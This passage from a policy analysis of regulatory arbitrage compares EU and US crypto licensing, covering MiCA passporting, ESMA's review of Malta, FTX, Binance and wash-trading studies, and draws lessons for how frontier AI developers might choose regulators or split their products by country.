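Real developers have rivals, which makes delay expensive. If the revenues in the example are for one year, waiting a month for a licence in A costs about 8, four times as much as filing. The loss is larger if customers sign long contracts with a competitor in the meantime. Competition can also keep safety at the floor even when every developer would prefer to do more, because the first to spend more is at a disadvantage. Raising the floor for everyone removes this problem.

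Siegmann and Anderljung argue that companies in a market with only a few large competitors can more easily all adopt the same strict standard, so that none loses out to the others. Google and Facebook, for instance, both applied the EU's code of conduct on hate speech worldwide. Frontier AI also has only a few large competitors, but a developer that expects to gain a lasting lead from an early release has a strong reason not to join the others.

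Liability could make a developer go beyond the floor. If the stricter version reduced the damages the developer expected to pay in A by more than 10, the developer would sell that version there even if a second version cost nothing. This works only if victims can prove what caused their harm and the developer can afford to pay. A catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth, and it has no financial reason to prevent the part of the damage it could never pay for.

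Reputation can have a similar effect. Campaigners criticised Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and Siegmann and Anderljung think AI companies are particularly exposed to complaints from the press and their own employees about double standards. When an extra version costs 5, the developer earns 5 more by splitting its product, but losing just over 5% of its sales in A would wipe out that gain. Customers react only to differences they notice, however. They may complain if Europeans get better privacy settings, but they are less likely to find out that the European version is better at refusing to help with a biological weapon.

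B's floor protects people in B less when harm can cross borders. If the developer sells two versions, the floor protects them from mistakes in the model they use, but not from an attacker who uses the weaker version in A. For this kind of danger, the least safe version on sale anywhere matters more than the safest. If the developer leaves B, people there lose the benefits of the model and still face the attacker. B's government might therefore accept a somewhat lower floor if that kept the developer selling one version in both markets.

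Finally, governments can change the rules after a release. Suppose B raises the cost of its floor from 15% to 30%. A developer that can sell only one version now earns 94, while one that can build a second for 12 earns 107. Developers that expect such changes have a reason to make their models easier to split into separate versions, for example by relying more on filters they can adjust for each country than on safeguards built in during training. Bradford notes that companies may develop technology to divide products that were once indivisible. If they do, V falls and strict rules spread less. Frequent changes to B's floor could therefore weaken its effect in A, even if each change makes the model safer for people in B.

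## Crypto in Europe: one rulebook, many licensing authorities

A company can practise regulatory arbitrage even under identical written rules. If several authorities apply the same rule, and a licence from any of them is valid in all their countries, the company can look for the authority that checks least. The EU created these conditions for crypto firms with MiCA, which sets the same minimum requirements for 27 countries and leaves licensing to national authorities.

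### How a firm gets a licence

MiCA requires new crypto-asset service providers (CASPs) to obtain a licence in the strict sense. CASPs include companies that run an exchange, hold crypto-assets for customers, carry out their orders or advise them. Banks only have to notify their supervisor in advance, because they already hold a stricter licence.

A new firm goes through four steps:

1. It registers a company in an EU country where it will do at least part of its business. The company must have its management in the EU and at least one director who lives there.
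2. It sends the national authority a file on its business plan, owners, managers, computer security, defences against money laundering and methods for keeping customers' assets separate from its own. It must also hold capital of €50,000 to €150,000, depending on its services, or a quarter of its yearly fixed costs if that is more.
3. The authority has 25 working days to check that the file is complete and 40 more to decide. It can stop the clock for up to 20 working days to ask questions.
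4. With the licence in hand, the firm tells its home authority which other countries it wants to serve. The home authority passes the message on, and the firm can start there after 15 days at most.

Lawyers use the term "passporting" for this right to serve a group of countries with a licence from one of them. Under MiCA, the home country licenses the firm, and the other 26 countries only receive a notification. If one of those countries suspects a firm of breaking the rules, it must first take the matter to the home authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national supervisors. The country can act alone only if the problem continues.

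The home authority therefore does nearly all the vetting of a firm, mostly on behalf of people in other countries. Malta has about 0.1% of the EU's population, so almost all the potential customers of an exchange licensed there live elsewhere. Malta gets the jobs and fees, while other countries bear most of the losses if the exchange fails. Ireland is in much the same position with the technology companies.

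MiCA also leaves a lot to judgement. Two honest supervisors can disagree about whether a firm's managers are good enough or its business plan is realistic. ESMA tries to narrow these differences with non-binding guidance on licensing. For example, it asks authorities to check that a firm's executives have effective technical knowledge of crypto.

### Different deadlines in different countries

Firms that were operating lawfully under national law before 30 December 2024 could carry on without a MiCA licence for up to 18 months. Each country could shorten that period, and many did.

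| Country | Length of the transition | End |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 6 months | Mid-2025 |
| Sweden | 9 months | September 2025 |
| Germany, Austria, Ireland | 12 months | End of 2025 |
| France, Malta, Luxembourg | 18 months | 1 July 2026 |

Permission to operate in one country during the transition did not extend to others, so an unlicensed firm that served both Dutch and French customers had to stop in the Netherlands a year before it had to stop in France. A newcomer could not gain time by moving to France or Malta, because the transition covered only firms that had already been in business.

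The last of these periods ended on 1 July 2026. ESMA's *Statement on the End of Transitional Periods under MiCA* (2026) told unlicensed firms to wind down their EU business by that day and to help customers move their assets to a licensed firm or a wallet they control themselves. Companies outside the EU can't serve EU customers without a licence unless the customer approaches them unprompted.

### Do firms shop for a lenient authority?

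In Reuters' *France aims to restrict crypto license 'passporting' in EU regulatory showdown* (2025), Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, who heads France's markets authority, the AMF, said crypto platforms were touring Europe in search of "a weak link that will give them a licence with fewer requirements", but she did not name any firms or countries.

The firms chose between countries. Coinbase, the largest US exchange, announced in 2023 that it would base its EU business in Ireland, but got its licence in Luxembourg in 2025. OKX, Crypto.com and Gemini got theirs in Malta, Kraken in Ireland and Bybit in Austria.

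A firm's choice of country doesn't prove that it was looking for weak checks. Malta has had its own crypto law since 2018, and because that law resembles MiCA, a firm that already complied with it could reuse much of the work. Malta also has low taxes for foreign-owned companies and English as an official language. None of these advantages makes customers less safe. The share of applications each authority refuses would be better evidence, as would a list of firms that withdrew an application in one country and succeeded in another.

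Some evidence also suggests that firms did not generally rush to the weakest authority. At the end of 2025, ESMA's register listed more licences from Germany and the Netherlands than from any other country, and neither has a reputation for leniency. They led partly because their early deadlines forced local firms to apply while French and Maltese firms could still wait. The number of licences is also a poor guide to the number of customers, because one large exchange can serve more people than dozens of small brokers. Even so, many firms clearly did not mind a demanding supervisor, or thought its licence would help them win business.

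### ESMA's review of Malta

The best evidence on the quality of the checks comes from a single licence. Malta had approved several firms within weeks of MiCA's start, and CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* recalls that a senior regulatory official had asked how such a small country could approve them with due care. ESMA then sent a committee of staff from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national supervisors to examine how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed one CASP, which ESMA did not name. ESMA published the results on 10 July 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta* (2025).

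BusinessNow.mt reports the three ratings:

| What ESMA examined | Rating |
|---|---|
| Supervisory set-up and resources | Fully meets expectations |
| Supervision and use of powers | Largely meets expectations |
| Authorisation of the firm | Partially meets expectations |

When the MFSA granted the licence, material issues were still unresolved in the firm's business plan, governance, conflicts of interest, computer risks and anti-money-laundering controls. These are most of the subjects an application has to cover. ESMA concluded that the MFSA should have been more thorough and taken more time.

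ESMA's favourable ratings matter just as much for explaining what went wrong. It found that the MFSA had enough staff and good expertise, although people usually suspect a small country's supervisor of being understaffed. It praised the MFSA's recruitment of crypto specialists and its cooperation with other authorities, and called its response to later events at the firm "largely appropriate and proportionate". The MFSA seems to have known what to look for but to have granted the licence before the firm had fixed every problem.

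A supervisor can defend that approach on the grounds that it may learn more from watching a firm operate than from reading another draft of its plans, and that it can attach conditions to a licence. But the firm can use its passport to serve the whole EU within about two weeks, so people in 26 other countries bear the risk while the home authority waits for the firm to fix the problems.

In its reply, the MFSA (2025) said it was largely meeting expectations and was adopting the recommendations. Its head of supervision, Christopher Buttigieg, told BusinessNow.mt that the authority had set itself a deadline of the end of September. He also pointed to its record under Malta's earlier crypto law, when only 13 of more than 180 registered companies ended up with a licence, which suggests that the authority does not approve everyone.

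Malta's statements also show why its neighbours worry. Buttigieg recalled that in 2017 the government wanted the technology behind crypto to become a new pillar of the economy. The MFSA's chief executive hoped the review would give "further confidence to those considering licensing in Malta". A supervisor that hopes to attract firms has a reason to license them quickly, even if nobody tells it to be lenient.

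ESMA reviewed one licence, granted in Malta, and did not compare Malta with other countries. Its findings show that a firm with unresolved problems could get an EU-wide licence, but not that this was more likely in Malta than elsewhere. ESMA addressed some of its recommendations to every national authority.

### France's threat to refuse passports

Two months later the French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities called for changes to MiCA, saying that its first months had revealed major differences in supervision. Consob's *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European* (2025), published by the Italian one, lists four proposals:

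- ESMA should supervise the major CASPs directly. The three authorities called this the only way to prevent "opportunistic choices between countries".
- Firms that carry out customers' orders should use only trading platforms that comply with MiCA or equivalent rules. At present a licensed EU firm can pass orders to a platform outside the EU that MiCA doesn't cover.
- An independent auditor should check a firm's cybersecurity before it gets a licence, and again at regular intervals.
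- Authorities should clarify how they examine white papers, the documents that describe a new token, and perhaps create a single place to file them.

Of these proposals, only direct supervision by ESMA would address differences in how strictly national authorities check companies. The proposals on foreign platforms and audits would raise the rulebook's minimum requirements. Bybit's case supports requiring an audit. Hackers stole about $1.5 billion from its main exchange in February 2025, and three months later Austria, one of the three countries now calling for audits, licensed its European company.

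Barbat-Layani also threatened that France might refuse to accept licences passported from other countries, an option she called the "atomic weapon" and admitted was legally very complex. MiCA lets a host country take measures against a particular firm that it suspects of a breach, but not reject another country's licences in general, so France would have needed evidence against each firm.

The threat made more sense as a way to pressure other governments. If each country accepted only the licences it trusted, a firm might need the agreement of 27 authorities, and the single market for crypto would break up. Governments that wanted to keep the passport therefore had a reason to accept a central supervisor.

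### The dispute over central supervision

Malta objected at once (Reuters, *Malta's financial regulator opposes push to centralise EU crypto supervision*, 2025). The next day, the MFSA (2025) argued that nine months was too short a time to judge MiCA and that another layer of supervision might harm competitiveness and innovation.

The European Commission went further than the three authorities had asked. On 4 December 2025 it proposed moving the supervision of CASPs from national authorities to ESMA, as Arendt's *Market Integration Package* describes. A Council of the EU paper confirms that the proposal covered all CASPs, regardless of size. ESMA (2025) welcomed the proposal and said it was ready to supervise them.

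National governments narrowed the plan. By May 2026, a broad majority wanted ESMA to take over only significant firms, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026). They settled the key elements of their position on 9 October, according to the Council's *Savings and investments union* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reports that only the most significant cross-border CASPs would move to ESMA immediately.

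In its November financial stability review, the European Central Bank sided with ESMA and supported giving it the power to license, supervise and punish CASPs, according to CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026). In December the European Parliament's economic committee voted 38 to 8 for ESMA to supervise significant CASPs, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text.

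| Date | Who | Which CASPs ESMA would supervise |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | French, Austrian and Italian authorities | Major ones |
| December 2025 | European Commission | All |
| October 2026 | Council of the EU | The most significant cross-border ones at first |
| December 2026 | Parliament's economic committee | Significant ones |

Much now depends on what "significant" means. MiCA already uses the word for a CASP with an average of at least 15 million active users in the EU, which leaves out most exchanges. Under that definition, a medium-sized exchange could still choose its supervisor. If the law counted each company separately, a large group could also split its customers between two licensed companies and stay below the threshold.

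Governments have also discussed giving a national authority a vote when ESMA decides on a firm from its country. The vote would bring local knowledge into the decision, but also some of the local interest in pleasing the firm.

Malta's fullest case against centralisation is *Fixing European Oversight* (Buttigieg, July 2026). Buttigieg argues that ESMA can get the same results by making national supervisors work alike, without the upheaval of replacing them. He wants more peer reviews, shared data and analytical tools, ESMA staff taking part in national supervision, and a minimum amount of attention for every high-risk firm. He presents the licensing of CASPs as proof that this works, because ESMA's guidance sets out what every authority should expect from an applicant.

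His proposals would probably improve supervision, and his worry about lost expertise is reasonable because the MFSA has supervised crypto firms for years and ESMA would have to hire people. Parliament's committee partly agreed and would leave some duties with national authorities while ESMA builds up its staff.

But the Malta review is weak evidence that convergence works. ESMA found the problems after the firm had its licence, and it could only recommend improvements. Shared tools can correct a supervisor's mistakes, but they don't change who gains when a firm chooses where to get its licence. National supervisors who follow the same guidance still have different reasons to be quick or slow.

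### What happened at the deadline

Estimates of how many firms lost their place in the market vary widely. A week before the deadline, Euronews' *Neue EU-Kryptoregeln* (2026) reported that hundreds of firms faced exit. Six weeks after the deadline, Hodge's *Thousands of crypto firms miss EU license deadline* (2026) put the number in the thousands.

Both could be roughly right, depending on which firms one counts. Before MiCA, many countries only required crypto firms to register under money-laundering law, which was cheap. Poland's list alone had more than a thousand entries. Companies that registered but never found a customer also count among those that missed the deadline, though their disappearance neither harmed nor protected anyone. A better measure would be the number of customers who had to move their assets, or the share of trading that the departing firms had handled.

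Some firms had no authority at home that could license them. In December 2025 Poland's president vetoed the law that would have given the national supervisor its powers under MiCA, so Poland ended the year with no licences issued. In April 2026 ESMA stated that the July deadline applied in every country, including those that had not implemented MiCA. A Polish firm that wanted to continue had to set up a company in another EU country and apply there. Statistics on where firms apply don't show whether a firm went abroad out of necessity or to find a more lenient supervisor.

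For the firms that stayed, the written standard rose considerably. In many countries they went from a registration, which tests almost nothing, to a licence with rules on capital, management and the safekeeping of customers' assets. MiCA thereby raised the minimum safety standard even where supervision is weak, because a lenient authority must still ask for the documents and can later punish a firm that ignores them. That minimum is not especially high, since capital of €150,000 would do little for the customers of an exchange that lost $1.5 billion. Cyprus Mail's *EU launches consultation on future of crypto regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission began asking whether the rules are still suitable as traditional financial institutions enter the market.

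Nobody has yet measured the quality of supervision as clearly as the content of the law. Customers can look up whether an exchange has a licence, but they can't see how many questions were still open when the supervisor granted it. This makes it hard for a careful authority to be rewarded for its care and gives firms less reason to apply to one.

### Tether's USDT

MiCA also led one large company, Tether, not to apply for an EU licence at all. Tether issues USDT, the largest stablecoin, which is a token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. Since 30 June 2024, issuers of such tokens have needed an EU licence as a bank or an electronic money institution. They must keep at least 30% of the money they receive in bank deposits, or 60% if the token is classed as significant.

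Tether's chief executive, Paolo Ardoino, argued that the deposit rule would make a stablecoin less safe, because deposits of that size are mostly uninsured. In March 2023, for example, Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of the reserves behind USDC, Tether's main rival, and USDC briefly fell below 90 cents. Supporters of the rule reply that an issuer needs cash on hand when many customers want their money back at once. CryptoDesk reports that the European Central Bank has itself proposed revising the rules on reserves. Tether also had self-interested reasons not to seek an EU licence, since it would have exposed the company to much closer supervision.

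The EU had little direct power over Tether, but it could regulate the exchanges, which needed their own licences. In January 2025 ESMA told national authorities to make sure CASPs stopped offering unlicensed stablecoins by the end of March. Coinbase had already removed USDT for European customers in December, and Crypto.com followed in January. Kraken and Binance ended ordinary trading in USDT by the deadline, though Binance still let Europeans hold and transfer it.

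The exchanges went on selling USDT everywhere else. In the terms of the worked example, a second version cost them almost nothing, because they only had to hide the token from users in certain countries. Strict European rules therefore changed what Europeans could easily buy but not the product itself. The worldwide supply of USDT grew from about $140 billion to more than $180 billion during 2025. This growth doesn't measure how much business Tether lost in Europe, but it does show that Tether could afford the loss. Circle, the company behind USDC, had obtained a French licence in 2024 and could take over customers that Tether gave up.

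The EU has almost no similar way to reach an unwilling AI developer. The cloud companies and websites that distribute general-purpose models don't need an AI licence, so the EU can't threaten to withdraw one. It has to deal with the developer directly, which is difficult if the developer has no office or assets in Europe.

### Where an AI company can still choose its authority

A frontier developer can't choose its supervisor as a crypto exchange can, because the AI Office supervises frontier models for the whole EU. If OpenAI moved its European headquarters from Dublin to Valletta, the AI Office would still read its safety reports.

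Under MiCA, national supervisors can object to how another licenses firms, as those in Paris and Rome did when Malta licensed firms quickly. Central supervision by the AI Office lacks this check. If the office is short of staff, every developer in the EU gets the same light treatment, and no national authority has the job of checking the same models more strictly.

Data protection law still gives a developer some choice of regulator. The authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads most cross-border cases, and for OpenAI that has been Ireland since 2024. But the other authorities can object to a draft decision, and a European board then settles the dispute by binding vote. After such a vote in 2021, the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million instead of the €30 million to €50 million it had proposed. ESMA had no comparable power over the Maltese licence. The WhatsApp case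 suggests that national supervision can work reasonably well if the countries that bear the harm have a vote.

National authorities will also supervise many high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software that another company builds on a developer's frontier model. Settling in a lenient country helps a company less here than under MiCA, because the authority in each country where a system is used can investigate it and restrict it there. The Commission settles disagreements between countries.

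The choice is wider where a product needs a certificate. A maker of medical AI can go to a notified body in any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. The maker pays for the assessment, which gives these bodies a reason to be accommodating. In an older scandal, the French company PIP had a certificate from a German notified body while it secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and women in many countries received them. The EU has since tightened its control of notified bodies.

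Regulatory sandboxes make another kind of arbitrage possible. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before launch. The AI Act requires every member state to set one up or join one. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for what it does there. At the end it gets a report, which notified bodies and supervisors must take "positively into account". Taking part has the same legal effect in every member state.

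This is a weak form of passport. A company could pick the country with the most favourable sandbox and use the report to speed up checks elsewhere. But the report isn't a licence, and the company remains liable for harm its tests cause others. The authority can suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce. The Act requires the Commission to set common rules for entering, using and leaving sandboxes, which should limit the differences between countries. ESMA's experience suggests that common guidance won't remove them.

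Few companies have been through a sandbox so far. Spain started early and chose 12 projects in 2025. Small companies get priority, and frontier developers have less to gain because they deal mainly with the AI Office. Arbitrage is more likely among makers of specialised products such as medical or hiring software. An early sign of it would be companies applying to sandboxes in countries where they have no staff or customers.

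## Crypto in the United States: many licences and no single rulebook

A crypto exchange with a licence from Malta can serve all 27 EU countries under MiCA, but one with a licence from New York can serve only New York. To serve the whole United States, an exchange needs dozens of state licences and a federal registration. Depending on what it sells, it may also answer to one or both federal market regulators.

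### The layers of regulation

State money transmitter licences are the oldest layer. States created them for companies such as Western Union, which take a customer's money and promise to deliver it elsewhere. Every state except Montana requires one, and most apply the requirement to at least some crypto exchanges. It is a licence in the strict sense because the state checks the company's owners and finances before it can start business. States repeat much of each other's work in these checks, which concern the safety of customers' money more than the fairness of trading.

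In 2015 New York added a licence specifically for crypto, the BitLicense. The state's Department of Financial Services issues the licence and will also register frontier AI developers from 2027. *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that an exchange must have, among other things, capital, safe custody of customers' assets, an information security team and a disaster recovery system. It puts the cost of a licence at $20,000 to $100,000 even for an exchange that already complies. By June 2020 the department had licensed 25 companies, only six of which ran exchanges.

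At the federal level, exchanges must register with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which has treated them as money transmitters since 2013. They must also check their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. FinCEN doesn't assess a company before it opens, so this is a registration rather than a licence. But operating without the registration, or without a required state licence, is a federal crime.

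Two more federal agencies regulate the markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, such as shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives. If a token is a commodity rather than a security, as Bitcoin is, the CFTC can punish fraud in ordinary buying and selling (the spot market), but the law doesn't require a spot exchange to get a CFTC licence.

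| Layer | Authority | Does the firm need permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Money transmission | Nearly every state | Yes |
| BitLicense | New York | Yes |
| Anti-money-laundering rules | FinCEN | No, only registration |
| Exchange for securities | SEC | Yes, although the law calls it registration |
| Exchange for crypto futures | CFTC | Yes |
| Spot exchange for commodities | CFTC, for fraud and manipulation only | No |

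Much therefore depends on whether a token is a security. The usual test comes from *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.*, a 1946 Supreme Court case about the sale of plots in an orange grove. Under this test, a token is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. *Comparison of the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation* (Laucius, 2025) describes how the SEC and CFTC applied such older law to crypto through individual enforcement cases, which left companies uncertain about their duties.

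Officials and judges disagreed too. In March 2023, New York's attorney general argued in a lawsuit that ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, was a security, while the CFTC called it a commodity in a separate suit. That July, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that Ripple had not sold securities when it sold its token to the public through exchanges. Later that month, another judge in the same court rejected her reasoning.

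### What Congress has settled

Congress set the rules for stablecoins in the GENIUS Act of July 2025. Issuers must get approval from a federal or state regulator and back each coin with at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt. Issuers with up to $10 billion of coins can choose a state regulator if the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. Larger issuers must generally move to federal supervision.

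The act gave regulators a year to write the detailed rules. In December 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) proposed an application procedure for banks' stablecoin subsidiaries. The act takes effect on 18 January 2027 at the latest, and from July 2028 exchanges generally may not sell Americans stablecoins from unapproved issuers.

Tether, which declined to seek an EU licence for USDT, responded to the GENIUS Act by creating a second token. Anchorage Digital, a federally chartered bank, launched it for the US market in January 2026, while USDT continued abroad. In the terms of the worked example, Tether found a separate version worthwhile for America but not for Europe. The Act also lacks the EU rule that Tether objected to most, which requires issuers to hold a minimum share of reserves in bank deposits.

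Congress has not finished legislating for other tokens. The House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act by 294 votes to 134 in 2025. The bill would divide tokens between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC authority over spot exchanges. On 15 September 2026, a motion to start considering it in the Senate failed, with 49 votes in favour and 50 against. It needed 60 to pass. EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) points out that senators did not vote on the content of the bill. If the bill doesn't advance before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

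The vote left the work to the two commissions, which had already begun without Congress. In December 2025 the CFTC let the futures exchanges it supervises also offer spot trading in crypto. On 17 March 2026 the SEC published an interpretation of how the *Howey* test applies to crypto, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026). The CFTC joined the interpretation, which sorts tokens into types. On 18 August the SEC issued a 401-page proposal, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC Proposes New Rules for Investment Contracts Involving Crypto Assets* (2026). It would exempt some start-ups and fundraising from full registration and create a safe harbour, under which token sales that meet certain conditions would not be subject to securities rules.

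The proposal would also preempt (override) state requirements to register certain token sales. This would remove one duplicate layer of regulation for companies that issue tokens, but exchanges would still need money transmitter licences and, in New York, a BitLicense.

Agency rules are also easier to undo than statutes. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) notes that financial institutions must decide how much to invest under rules that a new administration, a court or a later law could change.

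### The companies that left New York

When New York adopted the BitLicense in June 2015, it gave existing companies 45 days to apply. Around ten of them stopped serving New Yorkers instead, including the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and ShapeShift. Kraken said the licence would cost it more than the New York market was worth. It stayed in San Francisco and kept serving customers in most other states.

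Kraken's decision resembles the case in the worked example where filing costs push a developer out of market B. ShapeShift had a different objection. It let people swap tokens without giving their names, and its founder didn't want to collect the personal data that New York required. A cheaper application would therefore not have kept ShapeShift in the state, though it would probably have kept Kraken.

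These exits are better evidence of withdrawal than of regulatory arbitrage, because the companies gave up their New York customers instead of continuing to serve them through a weaker regulator. The exits also do not prove that the licence was too strict, because it kept out worse companies than Kraken. FTX US, the American arm of the exchange FTX, had no BitLicense and did not accept New Yorkers, so they had no money there when it froze its customers' accounts in November 2022.

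### Exchanges that went offshore

FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas, where it had registered under a new crypto law. The exchange offered risky derivatives that US rules kept from ordinary investors. It officially excluded Americans, whom FTX sent to the much smaller FTX US. FTX's American founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, secretly used customers' deposits to fund his own trading firm. About $8 billion was missing when FTX collapsed, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

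Two of FTX's subsidiaries fared much better. LedgerX, a US derivatives exchange, had to keep customers' property separate under CFTC supervision. It stayed solvent, and the bankrupt group later sold it. FTX Japan, which had to follow strict Japanese rules on separating customers' assets, let customers withdraw their money again in February 2023. FTX US had state money transmitter licences and a FinCEN registration, but went into bankruptcy with its parent.

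This comparison is unusually informative because the same man controlled all these companies, which rules out the explanation that honest owners chose strict regulators. But FTX had bought LedgerX and the Japanese business from other owners, so some of the difference may come from the staff and systems those businesses already had. The comparison also suggests that what a licence requires matters more than how many licences a company holds. FTX US had many, but the rule that would have protected its customers best was the one on keeping their assets separate.

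Binance, the world's largest exchange, broke American law more directly. It grew after 2017 without a fixed headquarters and took on many US customers without registering with FinCEN. In 2019 it announced it would block Americans and opened a separate US exchange for them. But its staff helped some of the most valuable US customers hide their location and stay on the main exchange. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", according to US prosecutors.

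In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to failing to register, breaking anti-money-laundering law and breaching sanctions. It agreed to pay about $4.3 billion and accept an outside monitor. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in 2025. Binance kept its business outside the United States and remained the largest exchange, so the strategy may still have been profitable despite the penalty.

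### Many rules, unclear rules and weak enforcement

People often cite all these cases as proof that a fragmented system drives companies abroad. They actually involve three different problems.

The number of rules matters most to a company that is willing to comply and can work out the cost. Each extra state adds an application, a fee and a wait, so a small company may skip states where it expects few customers. Fewer or shared applications would help such a company and would not require weaker standards.

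Unclear rules can leave a company unable to find out whether it needs permission at all. Coinbase asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for crypto. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for running an unregistered securities exchange, then dropped the case in February 2025 under new leadership. Some companies responded to the uncertainty by keeping Americans out of their token sales. The law firm Dechert (2026) writes that some issuers were pushed to do transactions offshore, which left US investors with fewer options and protections. A single federal regulator applying the same vague test would not have solved this problem.

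Enforcement was the main problem with Binance. FinCEN had published its position on exchanges four years before Binance opened, and Binance's managers knew they were breaking the rules. A shorter or clearer rulebook would have made little difference to a company that expected to earn more by ignoring it. The authorities did not obtain a guilty plea until six years after Binance launched.

The three problems can make each other worse. When several authorities each supervise one part of a company, there may be none that sees the whole. The CFTC supervised LedgerX, the states licensed FTX US and the Bahamas regulated the main exchange, but the fraud ran through a trading firm that none of them supervised. Unclear rules also let a dishonest company present a prosecution as a dispute about what the law means.

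For frontier AI, the similar acts of California, New York and Illinois mainly create the first problem. The unpublished federal review framework creates the second. It is not known how serious the third will be, because most of the enforcement powers are new.

### Do licensed exchanges cheat less?

The best-known evidence that licences raise standards concerns wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. Exchanges have a strong motive to do this because investors look for busy ones. Cong and colleagues found that the popular website CoinMarketCap ranked exchanges almost entirely by reported volume. An exchange that faked 70% of its volume could climb at least 25 places.

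The study covered about 448 million trades in four cryptocurrencies on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. It counted three exchanges as regulated because New York had licensed them. The other 26 had no New York licence, although some had licensed subsidiaries elsewhere. Of the 26, ten had heavy web traffic and 16 were less well known.

Nobody outside an exchange can normally see who is behind a trade, so the study looked for three patterns that real trading tends to produce:

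- First digits. In many kinds of data, the share of numbers that begin with the digit N is log₁₀(1 + 1/N), a pattern known as Benford's law. About 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9.
- Round sizes. People like round numbers. On one regulated exchange, 16.4% of trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin were for exactly 0.02, while the most common unrounded size nearby made up only 2.5%.
- Large trades. In ordinary financial markets, the share of trades larger than x falls roughly in proportion to x^−α, where α is between 1 and 2.

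The regulated exchanges passed every test. The better-known unregulated ones failed about 20% of theirs, and the less well-known ones failed more than 60%.

To estimate how much trading was fake, Cong and colleagues used the fact that automated programs, which do most wash trading, rarely choose round sizes. Suppose, in a simplified example, that honest exchanges have 70 units of unrounded volume for every 30 of round volume. If another exchange reports 60 units of round volume and 940 of unrounded, one would expect only 140 of the unrounded units to be real, so the other 800, or 80% of its total, look fake. The study's statistical version of this method gave the following results:

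| Exchanges without a New York licence | Estimated share of volume that was fake |
|---|---|
| Better known | 53% |
| Less well known | 82% |
| All, on average | 77.5% |

The exact percentages are uncertain. The method uses regulated exchanges as its benchmark for honest trading, so it overestimates fraud if unregulated exchanges attract more legitimate automated trading. An alternative estimate based on first digits put the fake share at only 16% on unregulated exchanges and 3% on regulated ones. Cong and colleagues consider this a lower bound because it misses fake trades that follow the usual pattern of digits. The gap is large under either method, though its size varies greatly.

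It is much harder to say whether New York's licence caused the gap. Honest exchanges may be more willing to apply, and a regulator may reject dishonest ones. The regulated exchanges were also older. Among unregulated exchanges, those more than five years old faked an estimated 48% of their volume, compared with 83% for younger ones. Adjusting for age and other visible differences lowered the unregulated average to about 61%, so age explains part of the gap but not most of it. Such adjustments cannot account for how honest an exchange's managers are.

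Cong and colleagues make no causal claim. They suggest that the licence may discipline exchanges, signal their quality or screen out bad ones. They doubt that signalling is the full explanation, because exchanges still did not wash trade once licensed, but an exchange that was always honest would behave the same way.

A stronger test would follow the same exchange before and after it got a licence. The data cover only four months, and all three exchanges were already licensed by then. Coinbase's history is mixed. In 2021 it paid the CFTC $6.5 million over misconduct that included wash trades by an employee in 2016, before New York licensed it. But the CFTC also found that two of Coinbase's own trading programs had sometimes traded with each other until September 2018, more than a year after it was licensed.

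Even if the licence only separated honest exchanges from dishonest ones, it gave customers useful information, but few seem to have acted on it. The five licensed spot exchanges had 0.8% of the trading volume reported worldwide. If 77.5% of other exchanges' reported volume was fake, the licensed exchanges' real share was still only about 3.5%. A strict licence can therefore protect customers of licensed exchanges while leaving most of the market unchanged.

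### The same banks under two examiners

US banking offers a better test of supervision, because many banks can't choose who examines them. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same rules and give each bank a rating from 1 (best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. The timetable was fixed in advance, so federal examiners were no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank was in trouble.

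Federal examiners were consistently tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of those that took a bank to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The difference was largest in the rating for management, which depends most on an examiner's judgement. Governance was also among the unresolved problems in the crypto licence that ESMA reviewed in Malta.

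The banks behaved differently depending on who examined them. Under federal examiners they held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits, but their lending didn't grow any more slowly. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before a federal inspection. If banks prepared for the tougher examiner in this way, the real gap in strictness was probably wider than the ratings suggest.

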